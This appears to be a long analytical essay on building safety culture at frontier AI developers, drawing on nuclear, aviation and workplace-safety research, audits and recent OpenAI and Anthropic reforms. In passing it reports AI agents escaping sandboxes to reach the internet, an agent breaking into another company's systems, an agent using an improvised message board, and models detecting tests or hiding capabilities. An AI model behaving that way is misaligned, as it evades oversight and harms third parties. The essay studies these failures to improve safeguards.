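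- Developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance, an approach with the name "affirmative safety".
- A single regulator, similar to the NRC for nuclear power or the FAA for aviation, would oversee models during development, testing and use.
- Private auditors would check governance and security under public supervision, while a public body would run the most safety-critical tests itself.
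- The law would make developers liable for catastrophes and require insurance, perhaps with a limit on liability and government cover above it.
- Developers would decide in advance which accidents and near misses they have to report.

Hatz finds these works quite optimistic, but their optimism is weak evidence that the proposals would succeed, because the review left out works that made no recommendations. A researcher who studied the nuclear case and found nothing worth borrowing would not appear in it. Hatz also argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, since it can show that a nuclear policy won't work for AI. That is fair, but someone running a launch review next month mostly needs the practices that do transfer.

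The review also describes a 2022 model of a race between developers, in which Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Redundancy could have this effect, because executives who believe that three safeguards protect them may approve a launch that they would have delayed with one.

### Manheim's objections

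David Manheim, who studies AI risk, wants developers to have a strong safety culture but thinks they can't simply import one. His preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* gives several reasons. People pay attention to a risk if they face it constantly or would suffer from a failure themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on others. Most safety cultures depend on routines such as checklists and exercises, which suit current dangers better than unfamiliar ones. Such cultures also need agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks. AI developers took their norms from academia, where few researchers think about harm from their work, and from start-ups that want to move fast. Established cultures are also hard to change.

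The rarity of serious accidents alone does little to stop staff from staying alert. Almost no one who works at an American nuclear plant today was present at a meltdown, but staff stay alert by practising in simulators and treating minor faults as warnings. AI developers can do the same if they have minor failures to learn from, and they had many in 2026.

Those failures also weaken the point about routines, which was stronger when AI models mostly produced text. Before each run, a team working with agents can use a checklist to confirm that the network connections are closed, the monitoring covers the run, and someone on duty has the power to stop it. But a checklist would not reveal that a model is hiding what it can do.

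Manheim is partly right about who suffers. Reactor operators work next to the reactor, and their employer could lose a plant worth billions of dollars. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, much of the immediate harm falls on that company. But staff who think AI may kill everyone presumably think they are at risk too.

Disagreement about the risks is a more serious problem. Everyone at a nuclear plant knows that a meltdown is possible and that they have to prevent it, while two engineers at an AI developer may disagree about whether their work could cause a catastrophe. They can still agree that an agent should not leave its sandbox. A company could therefore build its safety habits around preventing the failures that nearly all its staff recognise, while staff continue to argue about the rest.

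The difficulty of changing a culture is a reason to start early rather than give up. The American nuclear industry began its reforms in 1979, after more than 20 years of running commercial reactors, though it took a partial meltdown to prompt them. Manheim also somewhat overstates how seriously other industries take safety. He writes that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals understand that a safety problem will stop everything, but the Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept running for years while acid ate into its reactor lid.

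### Reactors, models and the equipment around them

Nuclear engineers know what they are trying to prevent and can measure how close they are to it. US rules, for example, require a reactor's emergency cooling to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in an accident. Above roughly that temperature, the metal reacts quickly with steam, which produces more heat and makes the tubes brittle. The limit stays valid from year to year because it depends on the properties of the metal.

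AI developers have no such number. They can measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but the score depends on the tools and prompts they give the model, and nobody knows which score would mean a catastrophe is likely. Testing a model also differs from testing steel because the model may detect the test. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's worry that models are getting better at this and might behave differently in real use.

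A reactor also changes slowly. Its first US licence lasts up to 40 years, so staff have time to learn its weaknesses. At OpenAI, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, or about one every three and a half months. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The comparison works better for the equipment around a model. Network controls, passwords, alarms and data centres mostly carry over from one model to the next, and a developer can inspect and maintain them much as a nuclear plant does its valves. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July and September through weaknesses in this equipment. But the developer has to repeat the tests for each more capable model because an agent, unlike cooling water, might search for weaknesses.

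Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety science. They argue that safety depends on people, incentives and organisations as well as technology, and that an accident can happen even if every component works as intended. They refuse to treat AI as a disaster in itself and think that talk of existential risk distracts from real systems. Robinson would disagree about this, but he wants many of the same reforms, so a company can improve how it handles warnings without first settling the argument about extinction. Kroll and colleagues' case is less convincing for a model that behaves well only when watched, since none of the accidents they discuss involved a machine that did this.

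### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI defends releasing models in steps as the best way to find problems nobody has thought of. In its early 2025 statement, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with "outsized caution" and at first held back GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now expects gradual progress, in which each system is practice for the next. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the company learns from releases how people misuse a model, and society gets time to adapt.

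OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a good example. During limited internal use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure. Its existing tests had missed them, and staff could hardly have written tests for failures they had not imagined. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

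However, this example supports careful trials inside the company more than public releases, because the number of users was limited and OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly. But internal use is not always safe. The break-in at Hugging Face that same month also involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Robinson grants that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), but he thinks this method guarantees periodic failures, with higher stakes as the models become more capable. His alternative, quoted by Drudge Retort, is "something much closer to perfection the first time".

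OpenAI and Robinson could agree completely about how much the company learns from each generation of models and still reach opposite conclusions, because expected harm also depends on how fast the potential damage grows. As an invented example, suppose those lessons halve the chance of a serious failure in the next generation, while greater capability triples the damage such a failure would do. The expected harm then rises by half with every generation and is more than seven times as high after five. If the damage grows by only half each time, the expected harm falls by a quarter per generation. The calculation assumes that the company can learn from every failure, which would not be true of an irreversible one.

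Nuclear power and aviation became safe in large part by learning from accidents, not by getting everything right the first time. Robinson can reply that AI developers can learn from those accidents without repeating them, which is true for backup systems and emergency drills. But no other industry has learned how a very capable model behaves when nobody is watching. Learning this seems to require some trial and error, and developers should at least keep each trial small and easy to reverse.

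The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* summarises Robinson's complaint that companies discover problems after deployment instead of proving beforehand that they can control their systems. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a similar objection to the 2025 statement, which he thought subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch faced much the same demand for proof of danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, says in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI's plan relies on unproven assumptions, and asks the company to take responsibility for proving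 them.

Affirmative safety would put the burden of proof on the developer, but a strict version might prohibit every new model, because nobody can yet prove much about how a new model will behave. OpenAI's policy has always left room to hold models back. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, and in 2026 OpenAI cancelled a launch after poor test results. The company has thresholds for individual models, but does not appear to have published one for abandoning continuous deployment.

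### Which nuclear lessons transfer

Nuclear practices differ in what they need in order to work, and this largely determines whether an AI developer can use them.

| Nuclear practice | What it needs | Can an AI developer adopt it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Working staff may stop a dangerous operation | An organisation that supports them | Yes |
| Staff report small faults and someone finds the cause | An organisation that reads the reports and acts | Yes |
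| Crews rehearse emergencies | An organisation that makes time for it | Yes, for failures it can imagine |
| Numerical limits on risk | A known hazard and data on failures | Only for frequent, measurable failures |
| A licence before operation | An outside body that can refuse | No |
| Peer review tied to insurance | Outside bodies that act on the results | Only the review |

A developer doesn't have to wait for its rivals or for a law before giving its staff the power to stop a run. OpenAI gave its staff that power in August 2026, though the confusion in September suggests that staff also need to practise using it.

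Low-level reporting probably offers the most benefit for the least money. Under a system like a nuclear plant's, the OpenAI team that saw an agent using an improvised message board in May 2026 would have filed a report that day, and somebody outside the team would have had to grade it. That person might have misjudged it, but the report would have been on record when the outage began in July. The system would need a good way to sort reports, because thousands of agents can produce far more oddities than the staff of a power plant.

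Numerical risk limits are much harder to transfer to AI. The nuclear industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly risk per reactor is below 1 in 10,000. Nuclear engineers instead estimate the risk by collecting failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts, then calculating which combinations of failures would damage the core. AI developers have no comparable records for the catastrophes they fear, and their safeguards may fail together.

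Tests could set an upper limit on how often more common events happen. A million test runs without an escape would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three runs in a million end in one. This estimate is useful only if the tests resemble real work and the model doesn't act differently because it recognises them. If either condition fails, the estimate may be worse than having none, because managers can use it to dismiss an engineer's objection.

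A company can't license itself, because a licence is valuable only if somebody else can refuse it. The Straits Times reports, however, that after a White House meeting on September 29, 2026, top executives of American AI companies said they had committed to regulating themselves, with internal controls and outside analysts. The analysts' role would be a little like that of INPO's inspectors. But INPO's findings affect what plants pay for insurance, and at Peach Bottom even INPO got little done until the NRC ordered a shutdown.

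Peer review would also be awkward among frontier AI developers because they compete so directly. A power company loses little by showing another utility how it maintains its pumps, but an AI researcher who inspects a rival's training runs may learn valuable secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Independent evaluators partly avoid this problem because they don't build competing models.

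Shared liability might give developers a reason to accept inspection. If every frontier developer had to pay part of the cost of any developer's accident, as reactor owners do, each would want to know how careful the others were. Such a system can start before anyone has much data. Congress set up the American one in 1957, when commercial nuclear power had barely begun, by capping liability and promising government cover. But a cap leaves the public with the risk above it, which could be very large for AI.

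### Does it help that AI staff know the danger?

Many staff at AI developers are more worried about their technology than most people at NASA or Boeing were before their accidents. This should help somewhat, because people who fear a catastrophe need less persuading to accept a delay or report something strange.

But Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind accidents such as Challenger and Chernobyl were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting on them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol feared the failure that destroyed Challenger but did not have the power to stop the launch. Similarly, most of the people at AI developers who fear that AI could cause human extinction do not have the power to stop a model's release.

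A general fear of AI is also different from knowledge of a particular fault. An engineer may put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent without knowing that a colleague saw an agent on a message board last week. The fear gives the engineer a reason to be careful, but they can only fix the fault if somebody tells them about it. Nuclear plants put most of their effort into making sure that people report faults to those who can fix them.

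Fear can even make staff less cautious. If they believe a more reckless rival will build dangerous AI first, they may accept a shorter test to stay ahead. Power companies had commercial reasons to hurry, but none thought the world would be in danger if another utility opened its reactor first. A developer could compare teams to find out whether its staff's concern affects their work. If teams do similar work under similar monitoring, and the most worried ones report no more small faults than the others, their worry is probably not making the company much safer.

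## What makes staff trust and follow safety rules?

Staff follow safety rules more often when their direct supervisors regularly bring up safety and senior managers support them. The best evidence comes from field experiments in factories that measured what workers did and what they thought the priorities were. No frontier AI developer has published a similar experiment. The evidence is weaker for the remedies most often proposed for AI developers, such as independent safety teams and outside audits, although an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests how to make audits more honest.

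### The supervisor feedback experiments

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly split the supervisors of 26 teams at a heavy manufacturing company into two groups of 13. Students phoned workers at random times and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor in their last conversation. Supervisors in one group saw their team's average answers in two private sessions, six weeks apart, and set themselves goals. The graduate students who ran these sessions had about an hour's training. The other group got no feedback until the study ended.

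Workers noticed the change. On a scale from 1 to 3, their ratings of how much importance their supervisors gave safety rose from 1.84 to 2.78 in the feedback group, and from 1.68 to 1.89 in the other. Safety climate scores rose from 3.32 to 3.93 out of 5 with feedback and barely changed without it. Two outside consultants, who didn't know which teams were in which group, rated how well each team controlled its hazards. Their ratings rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 in the feedback group and stayed at about 6 in the other. The consultants' ratings are the most convincing result, because workers may flatter their supervisor in a questionnaire but can't easily hide hazards such as an unguarded machine from an observer.

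The study has some weaknesses. The last measurements came six to eight weeks after the feedback ended, and the researchers had to cancel a one-year follow-up when the company changed owners. The paper also gives average teamwork ratings below 1 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least some of its figures must be wrong.

The method goes back to Zohar's 2002 experiment. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the share of supervisors' conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9 to 58 percent in the experiment, and that earplug use rose from 25 to 73 percent and was still at that level five months later.

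Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, then tried a version at three companies with 556 workers and 49 supervisors. Workers reported on short forms whether their supervisor had spoken to them in the past two hours, and about what. Every two weeks for three months, supervisors learned what share of these conversations had covered safety. The supervisors' managers compared their results and told them whether each result was good enough. Senior managers also received production figures, which showed that output had not suffered.

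| Site | Conversations that covered safety, before the feedback and four months after it | Unsafe behaviour that observers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% to 70% | Fell from about 20% to near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning section | 25% to 65% | Fell from about 30% to near zero |
| Pasta and baked goods factory | 54% to 68% | Fell from 16% to near zero |
| Dairy | 15% to nearly 50% | Fell to about 30% |

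These three trials had no control groups, so something else at the companies could have caused part of the improvement. The observers' presence does not explain it well, because they had also been there for the two months before the feedback began. But they watched only a few behaviours that each company had picked in advance, and workers may have kept taking other risks.

The dairy's results are the most instructive for AI developers. Workers there were supposed to keep doors shut, which meant stopping a forklift twice at every doorway, and many went on jamming the doors open. Compliance improved least with this rule, which took the most effort to follow. Throughout the trial, supervisors at the dairy also talked about quality more often than safety, and workers broke quality rules less often than safety rules. A two-week launch test takes far more time and effort than closing a door, so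 a few extra reminders from a manager will probably not be enough to ensure that staff complete it.

### Training that changed little

In *A systematic review of the safety climate intervention literature* (2019), 17 of 19 studies reported a significant improvement in safety climate. However, about half of them only compared workplaces before and after the intervention, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of many kinds of safety measure and found only modest, short-term effects for programmes that tried to improve safety climate.

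Some trials found no improvement in how well workers followed safety rules. Hammer, Truxillo and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors*, randomly assigned 21 groups of city construction and utility workers. Supervisors in about half of the groups took computer-based training on supporting their staff's safety and family life, tracked their own behaviour for two weeks, and joined a four-hour session with their team. A year later, their workers' blood pressure had improved, but these workers did not report following safety rules more than the other groups did. This may be because the supervisors monitored themselves and got no feedback from their workers. The trial was also small enough to miss a modest effect.

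Beckel and colleagues describe several other disappointments:

- At 20 construction companies, a 2.5-hour leadership course taught supervisors more about safety leadership, but nothing measurable changed among their workers.
- At a nuclear processing plant, one-day workshops improved attitudes only among leaders and better-paid staff. The researchers suspected that other staff saw the workshops as management's project.
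- On Swedish building sites, a course on planning work safely was followed by a worse safety climate, while sites without the course improved. Workers may have thought that the new planning meetings were really about efficiency, though two of the three sites had also just had layoffs and changes of management.

Two American railway programmes show how much managers' involvement matters. At Union Pacific, workers observed one another and gave feedback without punishment, and workers and managers together fixed the causes of the problems they found. Risky behaviour fell by 80 percent, and derailments and other incidents fell by 81 percent. Part of this drop was probably luck, because the programme began after a series of serious events, and incident rates tend to fall after an unusually bad period anyway. A similar programme at Amtrak failed. It had kept supervisors and managers off the steering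 committee, and staff weren't sure who was in charge.

Most of the trials that worked gave supervisors repeated feedback on what their staff heard from them, whereas several that failed gave people a course. A developer could copy the first kind cheaply. Every week, someone outside the management chain would ask a few engineers on each team whether their last conversation with their manager about a launch had mentioned safety, speed or both, and show each manager the team's average. Half the teams could start six months later and serve as a comparison.

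Dyreborg and colleagues found stronger evidence for engineering controls, which physically remove a hazard, than for changing how people behave. These controls worked best when nobody had to decide to use them. The closest equivalent for a launch test is a release system that blocks a model's publication until the test results have been entered. Someone will still be able to override the system, but doing so would leave a record, unlike forgetting to run a test.

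### Two models of a rule

In *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed decades of research on rules and found two opposing models. In the first, experts work out the one best way to do a job and managers impose it as a fixed limit on what staff may do. Departures from the rule count as errors or bad behaviour, and the remedy is better enforcement. In the second, rules are routines that skilled people develop through their work. The people who write rules can't foresee every situation, so competence includes knowing how to adapt a rule.

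Fixed limits are clear, easy to check and helpful to beginners. But they fit badly when the work varies, and managers who rely on them may never learn that staff have to break a rule to finish a job. Adaptable routines fit the work better, but outsiders struggle to audit them, and a series of sensible adaptations can add up to the kind of drift from safe practice that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

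Hale and Borys proposed combining the two by managing rules in a continuous cycle, in which the people who use a rule help write it and keep discussing with their supervisors whether it still works. Staff can then adapt a rule openly, which distinguishes adaptation from drift. Hale and Borys based the cycle on their reading of the research, not on a trial, and offered it as a standard of good practice for others to test.

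An AI developer needs both models. The rule that nothing is released until someone outside the product team has read the results should be a fixed limit, because the people most tempted to bend it are under deadline pressure. Testers' methods for finding a dangerous ability should be adaptable, because last year's prompts may not bring out what this year's model can do.

### One launch test through the cycle

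Take the invented two-week test from earlier, which checks whether a new model can help with cyberattacks and which executives waived in March, June and September. The cycle could go like this:

1. **Watch the rule in use.** A reviewer counts all the late launches, including those at which the test went ahead, and asks the testers what they really do. Suppose the test went ahead at three of six late launches, and that testers had quietly dropped its last stage.
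2. **Find out why people depart from it.** The testers say that the last stage needs a specialist who is usually booked for weeks. Executives say that two of the three models they exempted had barely changed. The first problem calls for another specialist, the second for a better rule.
3. **Ask whether a rule is the right tool.** The release system can block a launch without results, so nobody has to remember that part. Deciding what the results mean still takes judgement.
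4. **Rewrite it with its users.** Testers, security staff and a launch manager agree on a shorter test for models that have barely changed, and define "barely". Any other waiver needs a written reason, a named approver and a date for running the test.
5. **Try it out.** Testers run the new version on an older model that they know can carry out such attacks. If the test misses this ability, it isn't ready.
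6. **Approve and explain it.** Staff hear which danger the test addresses and why the company changed it.
7. **Revise or delete.** After every major new model, the team checks each stage again and removes those that no longer tell it anything.

The fourth step also has to take account of outside standards. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI developers (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. The two-week test allows only ten, and a team that wrote its rule only for its members' convenience might never notice the shortfall.

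The last step is risky for tests of rare abilities, which should find nothing on most models. Rerunning a stage on the older model from step five helps show whether the stage still works.

### Taking rules away

Deleting safety clutter should make the remaining rules more believable, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The best-known example concerns hospital paperwork. *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) describes how Hawaii Pacific Health asked staff to nominate anything in its electronic records that was badly designed, unnecessary or just stupid. One nomination was a click nurses had to make to record each hourly check on a patient. It took about 24 seconds each time, or roughly 1,700 nursing hours a month across four hospitals, so the company removed it.

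This shows that staff can find waste that managers have missed, and that a company can act on it quickly. It does not show that nurses then took other rules more seriously. A developer that tried something similar should answer every nomination, including those it rejects, because staff who hear nothing back have another reason to be cynical. It should also let someone other than the nominator check which danger the rule was meant to prevent.

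### Structural remedies

Better conversations with supervisors don't help much if executives overrule the results, so proposals for AI developers are often about who has power over a launch and who can see the records.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a safety team that reports outside the chain of managers responsible for release dates. This addresses the suspicion that whoever judges a safety test has an interest in the model passing it. At NASA before the Challenger launch, safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to fly. But a separate team can easily become ineffective if it learns about a model only when the product team sends a finished report, so it needs access to the work from the start.

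They also want this function to have the authority to halt a launch, and the managers trying to ship should not be able to override it. This authority would counter the belief that objecting is useless, but it has no effect if staff are afraid to use it. The board should therefore ask how often staff have used it and what happened to them afterwards. If a year passes without a halt, every model may have been ready, but the company should be able to show this from test results.

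Written answers to objections are easier to introduce and could start immediately. Under Barkett and colleagues' proposal, the company would record each safety objection, reply in writing and escalate it outside the management chain that is under pressure. Staff would no longer have to guess why managers went ahead. A standard reply saying that leadership has carefully considered the concern would defeat the purpose. In a useful reply, the company explains which evidence settled the matter and what result would have changed the decision. The person who objected should be able to dispute the reply once.

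Kroll and colleagues want organisations to give safety staff senior positions and to reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise almost everything. Rewarding them would show staff that criticism doesn't end careers. But others could also come to see criticism as the curmudgeon's job and politely ignore it.

Internal audit is a team of employees that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued that frontier developers need one. It would help most where staff suspect that managers hide waivers, because auditors could count the waivers and tell the board. Auditors who lack technical knowledge will tend to check only that a test report exists and is signed. Auditors should sometimes rerun part of a test, or ask the people who ran it what they left out.

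#### Outside compliance reviews

Staff may distrust even good internal auditors, since the company pays them and can dismiss them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues point out that the reviews can reassure employees, who usually can't see what other teams do, and suggest giving staff a lightly redacted report. They also cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior management.

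The paper describes three versions of a review. In the minimalist version, a big accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any launch to wait for the findings. In the comprehensive version, the reviewers include domain experts and also draw on internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems. A summary is published, and certain actions are delayed until the company complies in key areas.

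Only the second version would likely find the three waivers in the invented example. The first would confirm that the company has a launch test and a committee to oversee it, which the engineer already knew. It could even reduce trust, because staff who know about the waivers would see the company advertise a clean review.

A thorough review also has drawbacks, since reviewers may leak secrets and staff may censor themselves in interviews. Even a perfect review of compliance can't show that the framework is adequate, because a developer can fully comply with weak rules.

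#### The Illinois audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Making audits mandatory addresses the suspicion that a company will drop its voluntary checks when they become inconvenient. But it also gives companies a reason to hire the cheapest auditor who will sign off.

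An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how serious this problem can be. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned by lot, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

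AI audits will be harder than pollution audits, because a second auditor can't check a safety framework by repeating a measurement, as they can with a chimney reading. How auditors are chosen and paid therefore matters even more. Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence to judge how well audits and certification prevent accidents at work, so Illinois would do well to plan an evaluation of its audits before the first round begins.

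California already gives the published frameworks some legal force. Kodama and Chen explain that under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in that much about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the fine alone will not deter it. The law may matter more to staff, because an engineer who objects to skipping a test can now say that skipping it would be illegal, if the test is in the framework that the company has designated under California law. California's general labour law also protects any employee in the state who reports such a violation to the authorities or to a manager who can correct it, including engineers not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower rules.

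### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's main reforms were wider monitoring of training runs and clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run. The monitoring resembles an engineering control, since it works even if nobody remembers it. The new stopping rules address a different cause of distrust, the feeling that nobody on duty has the power to act. A realistic rehearsal, like the trial in the fifth step of the cycle above, might have revealed the problems OpenAI had in September with stopping an agent that reached the internet.

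OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that its release requirements now extend beyond dangerous capabilities. The cancellation probably did more for staff's trust than any announcement could, because a company that keeps its rules only for show would be very unlikely to cancel a launch just before its annual conference. But one cancellation doesn't establish a pattern, and staff whose own warnings went unanswered may give it less weight.

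Anthropic has changed how staff report breaches of its framework. Its 2024 policy let them notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously and gave them a way to reach the board if the report concerned that officer. Staff can now also go to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, which is an improvement for anyone who suspects the officer of breaking the rules.

Anthropic's reporting channel does less for employees who think reporting is useless, because the company's quarterly updates to its board don't tell them what happened. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the company to send monthly updates on its investigation to risk staff who anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Anthropic could send these updates to everyone who makes a report, and tell all staff how many reports it received and what it changed. Otherwise, staff can't tell whether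 the channel is effective or only produces updates for the board.

### Silbey's objection

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, doubts that anyone can engineer a safety culture. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she criticised writers who treat culture as a set of attitudes that cause accidents, or as a part of the organisation that managers can design. She thinks culture emerges from what people do together. Talk of shared values also tends to hide the different interests and unequal power of people in an organisation. If people blame an accident on poor culture, the remedy is often to retrain the workers with the least control over budgets and deadlines.

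The early Soviet account of Chernobyl, which blamed the operators and played down the reactor's design, is a good example of this. The reviews of workplace trials also partly support Silbey, since removing a hazard prevents more injuries than coaching people to be careful around it.

James Reason would say that managers can change practices, such as what they ask about and punish, and let attitudes follow. The feedback experiments partly support this, since workers' shared view of their supervisors' priorities changed within months. But that shared view is safety climate, and nobody knows whether the deeper culture changed too or whether the effect lasted after the company changed owners.

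Talking about culture can also be a way to hold leaders responsible. In experiments, Zohar tried to change supervisors and their managers, on the theory that workers were responding sensibly to what their bosses rewarded. David Robinson likewise used the word "culture" to criticise OpenAI's pace and habits, not his former colleagues.

Silbey's point about power is harder to answer. The refinery's supervisors kept talking about safety after the trial, probably because senior managers had made it part of their job, and those managers could presumably have reversed that. An engineer at an AI developer is in a similar position if a culture programme teaches them to speak up but still lets the same executives waive the test without giving a reason. Staff can judge such a programme by whether it takes any decisions away from the people who set the launch date.
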